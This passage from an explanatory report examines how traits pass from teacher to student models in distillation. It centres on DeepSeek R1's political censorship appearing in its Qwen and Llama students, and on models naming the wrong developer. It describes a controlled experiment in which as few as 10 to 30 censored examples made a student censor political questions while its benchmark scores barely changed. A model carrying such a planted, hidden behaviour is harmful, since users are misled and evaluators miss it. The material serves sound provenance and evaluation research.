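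*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that suits this situation better. It needs next-token scores from one model but only text from the other, so a developer could use scores from an open student and text from a closed teacher. It assumes that the teacher's provider doesn't detect the test questions and alter the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact tests that also work from text, but they require the possible ancestor's training data. A developer with a fully open student such as Olmo could use them to check whether a closed teacher descends from it. But they also require either a great deal of text from the teacher or retraining several language models.

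No ancestry test can rule out that the student has already learned from text the teacher generated. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web data used to train V3 Base, the model they built R1 from, may have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told referees R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that it did not publish the training data with its paper. A student with unrelated weights could therefore have some of its teacher's traits before the developer starts training it.

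### Political refusals in the R1 distilled models

DeepSeek's R1 distilled models are students from different model families than their teacher. According to the Vector Institute, DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples, with reasoning from R1 and other answers from DeepSeek-V3. R1 avoids many political questions about China, so we can check whether its students do too.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. R1 skips its usual reasoning on these prompts. It gives a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refuses outright in the rest. DeepSeek-V3, the other source of the students' training data, censored only about 13% of the same prompts.

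The clearest evidence of inheritance comes from the largest Llama-based student. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find topics that a model refuses to discuss. For each candidate topic, they had the model write six requests and then answer them. They counted the topic as forbidden if the model refused at either stage in at least half the cases. The student refused topics such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. Llama-3.3-70B, the model it started from, showed no such refusals.

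The search can miss topics. On Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data, it found 83% of the topics the model had learned to refuse. The search therefore doesn't prove that the original Llama would answer every question about these political topics, but it would be surprising if it had missed a whole group of them by chance.

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three Qwen-based students on 500 harmless prompts, 513 harmful ones and 1,455 political ones that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each student refused and, for the political prompts, the percentage on which it skipped its reasoning.

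| Student | Harmless, refused | Harmful, refused | Political, refused | Political, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.6 | 6.6 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.0 | 23.0 | 32.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 1.8 | 25.7 | 43.6 | 74.8 |

All three students refused political prompts more often than harmful ones, so general caution can't fully explain the refusals. On another 33 to 44% of political prompts, they skipped the reasoning but gave an answer, often one close to the Chinese government's position.

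It is harder to say how much of this came from DeepSeek, because Cyberey and Evans did not test the Qwen models the students started from. Some of the prompts came from a collection whose makers chose them because Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an earlier Qwen chat model, refused to answer them. The students might therefore have learned to avoid some of these subjects from Qwen's own training. The missing reasoning more likely came from DeepSeek, since R1 also omits its reasoning on these kinds of question.

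In published examples, R1, a Qwen-based student and the large Llama-based student also refuse in the same words, skipping their reasoning and replying, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Separate pretraining is unlikely to have produced the same sentence, in the same format and on the same subject. The simplest explanation is that some of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contained this reply. If so, the students learned a trait that was explicit in their training data, and the case provides little evidence about whether non-semantic signals can pass between families.

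### Why the measurements conflict

Naseh and colleagues got a very different result when they gave their 10,030 prompts to all six distilled models, which censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of the prompts. In an informal test, journalists at Fortune (2025) also found that the 8-billion-parameter student answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs.

The prompts explain some of the difference. About 90% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, and the collection excluded anything that the three comparison models flagged as unsafe. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of the prompts in a public set of 1,156 about the Chinese Communist Party. If Cyberey and Evans used similar prompts, some of the refusals in their study may have been ordinary safety behaviour. But that wouldn't explain why the students skipped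 their reasoning on 60 to 75% of the prompts in one study and almost never did so in the other.

A small formatting difference might explain the low rates that Naseh and colleagues found. DeepSeek recommends beginning each response with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed by a line break, so that the model doesn't skip reasoning. Cyberey and Evans supplied the marker without the line break. They found that the student's next token largely determined whether it reasoned. A single line break led to normal reasoning, while a double one ended the reasoning immediately. If Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's recommendation, their students had much less opportunity to skip the reasoning, and the low rates would mean that the format suppressed the trait, not that the students had failed to inherit it. Running both sets of prompts in both formats would test this.

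Rager and colleagues found that a model's numerical precision can also matter. The company Perplexity had trained the Llama-based student further to remove its political censorship. The 8-bit version of the resulting model, compressed to make it cheaper to run, refused questions on ten groups of topics, while the full-precision version answered questions on all ten. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one to customers, a problem it fixed in April 2025. A developer who wants to know whether a student has inherited a trait should therefore test the exact version that people will use, at the same numerical precision.

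### How few examples can pass on a refusal

Naseh and colleagues also ran an experiment with training data they controlled. They added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a dataset of 1,000 reasoning examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. With 30 added, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the censorship. The censorship also spread to other political subjects.

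Ten examples were enough to make the student censor 82% of the questions about Taiwan. When the experimenters replaced all ten answers with the same refusal, the figure rose to 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. As in the controlled studies of openly expressed traits, the student learned the behaviour even though it came from a different family than its teacher.

It is unclear how this scales to larger datasets. Thirty examples made up about 3% of the training data, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would be more than 23,000. A few dozen censored answers in a dataset that large might have little effect if the proportion matters most, but if the number matters most, a filter that missed 30 could let the trait through.

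Comparisons between companies can't settle how a released model came to refuse political questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) that models from different countries differ in their training data, architecture and alignment as well as in the rules their developers must follow. They instead give the same model requests that differ only in whether they concern China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refuse more often when the request concerns China.

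The same approach could make tests of inheritance more precise. Let $g$ be a model's refusal rate for requests about China minus its rate for the same requests about another country. The teacher's effect on a student is then approximately

$$g_{\text{student}} - g_{\text{control}}$$

where the control student learned from a teacher without the political refusals. Subtracting the rate for another country removes general caution, and subtracting the control student's value removes whatever the student would have picked up anyway, from pretraining or from any teacher's answers. Outsiders could run a version of this with public prompts, but they can't reproduce DeepSeek's distillation exactly without its 800,000 samples.

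### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name the wrong company as their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of the 41 models it tested through their public interfaces. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic. These counts overlap because some models named different companies in response to different approaches. The OpenAI and Anthropic groups both included models from the Allen Institute.

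*Just Ask* suggests that these claims reflect how much fine-tuning data comes from the leading companies' models. This is plausible, but ordinary web text also discusses ChatGPT and its rivals at length. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which a model gives links or documentation for another company's service, and attributes it to general training data that mentions popular services. A model could name OpenAI for the same reason without having trained on a dataset of OpenAI's outputs.

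The false claims are therefore a poor guide to the teacher's identity. For example, the reasoning data for Olmo 3 came mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so an Olmo 3 model that named OpenAI or Anthropic would not be identifying its main teachers. How the question is asked also affects the answer. *STEMMA* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named ancestry test, used adversarial prompts to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Models prompted this way may name a famous company regardless of who their teacher was.

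A model's output can also name the right maker and still be misleading about the model's ancestry. In one example from Naseh and colleagues, a distilled student's response to a question about Tiananmen Square identified the model as DeepSeek-R1, "independently developed" by DeepSeek, and then gave a refusal. DeepSeek released that student, but its weights came from Qwen or Llama.

A control student, trained from the same base on a different teacher's data, would help show whether a wrong name came from a particular teacher. If the control also started using that name, the base had probably learned it in pretraining, and fine-tuning on any chat data might have been enough to bring it out. The surveys of released models have no such controls, so they can show how common wrong names are but not how many came from a teacher.
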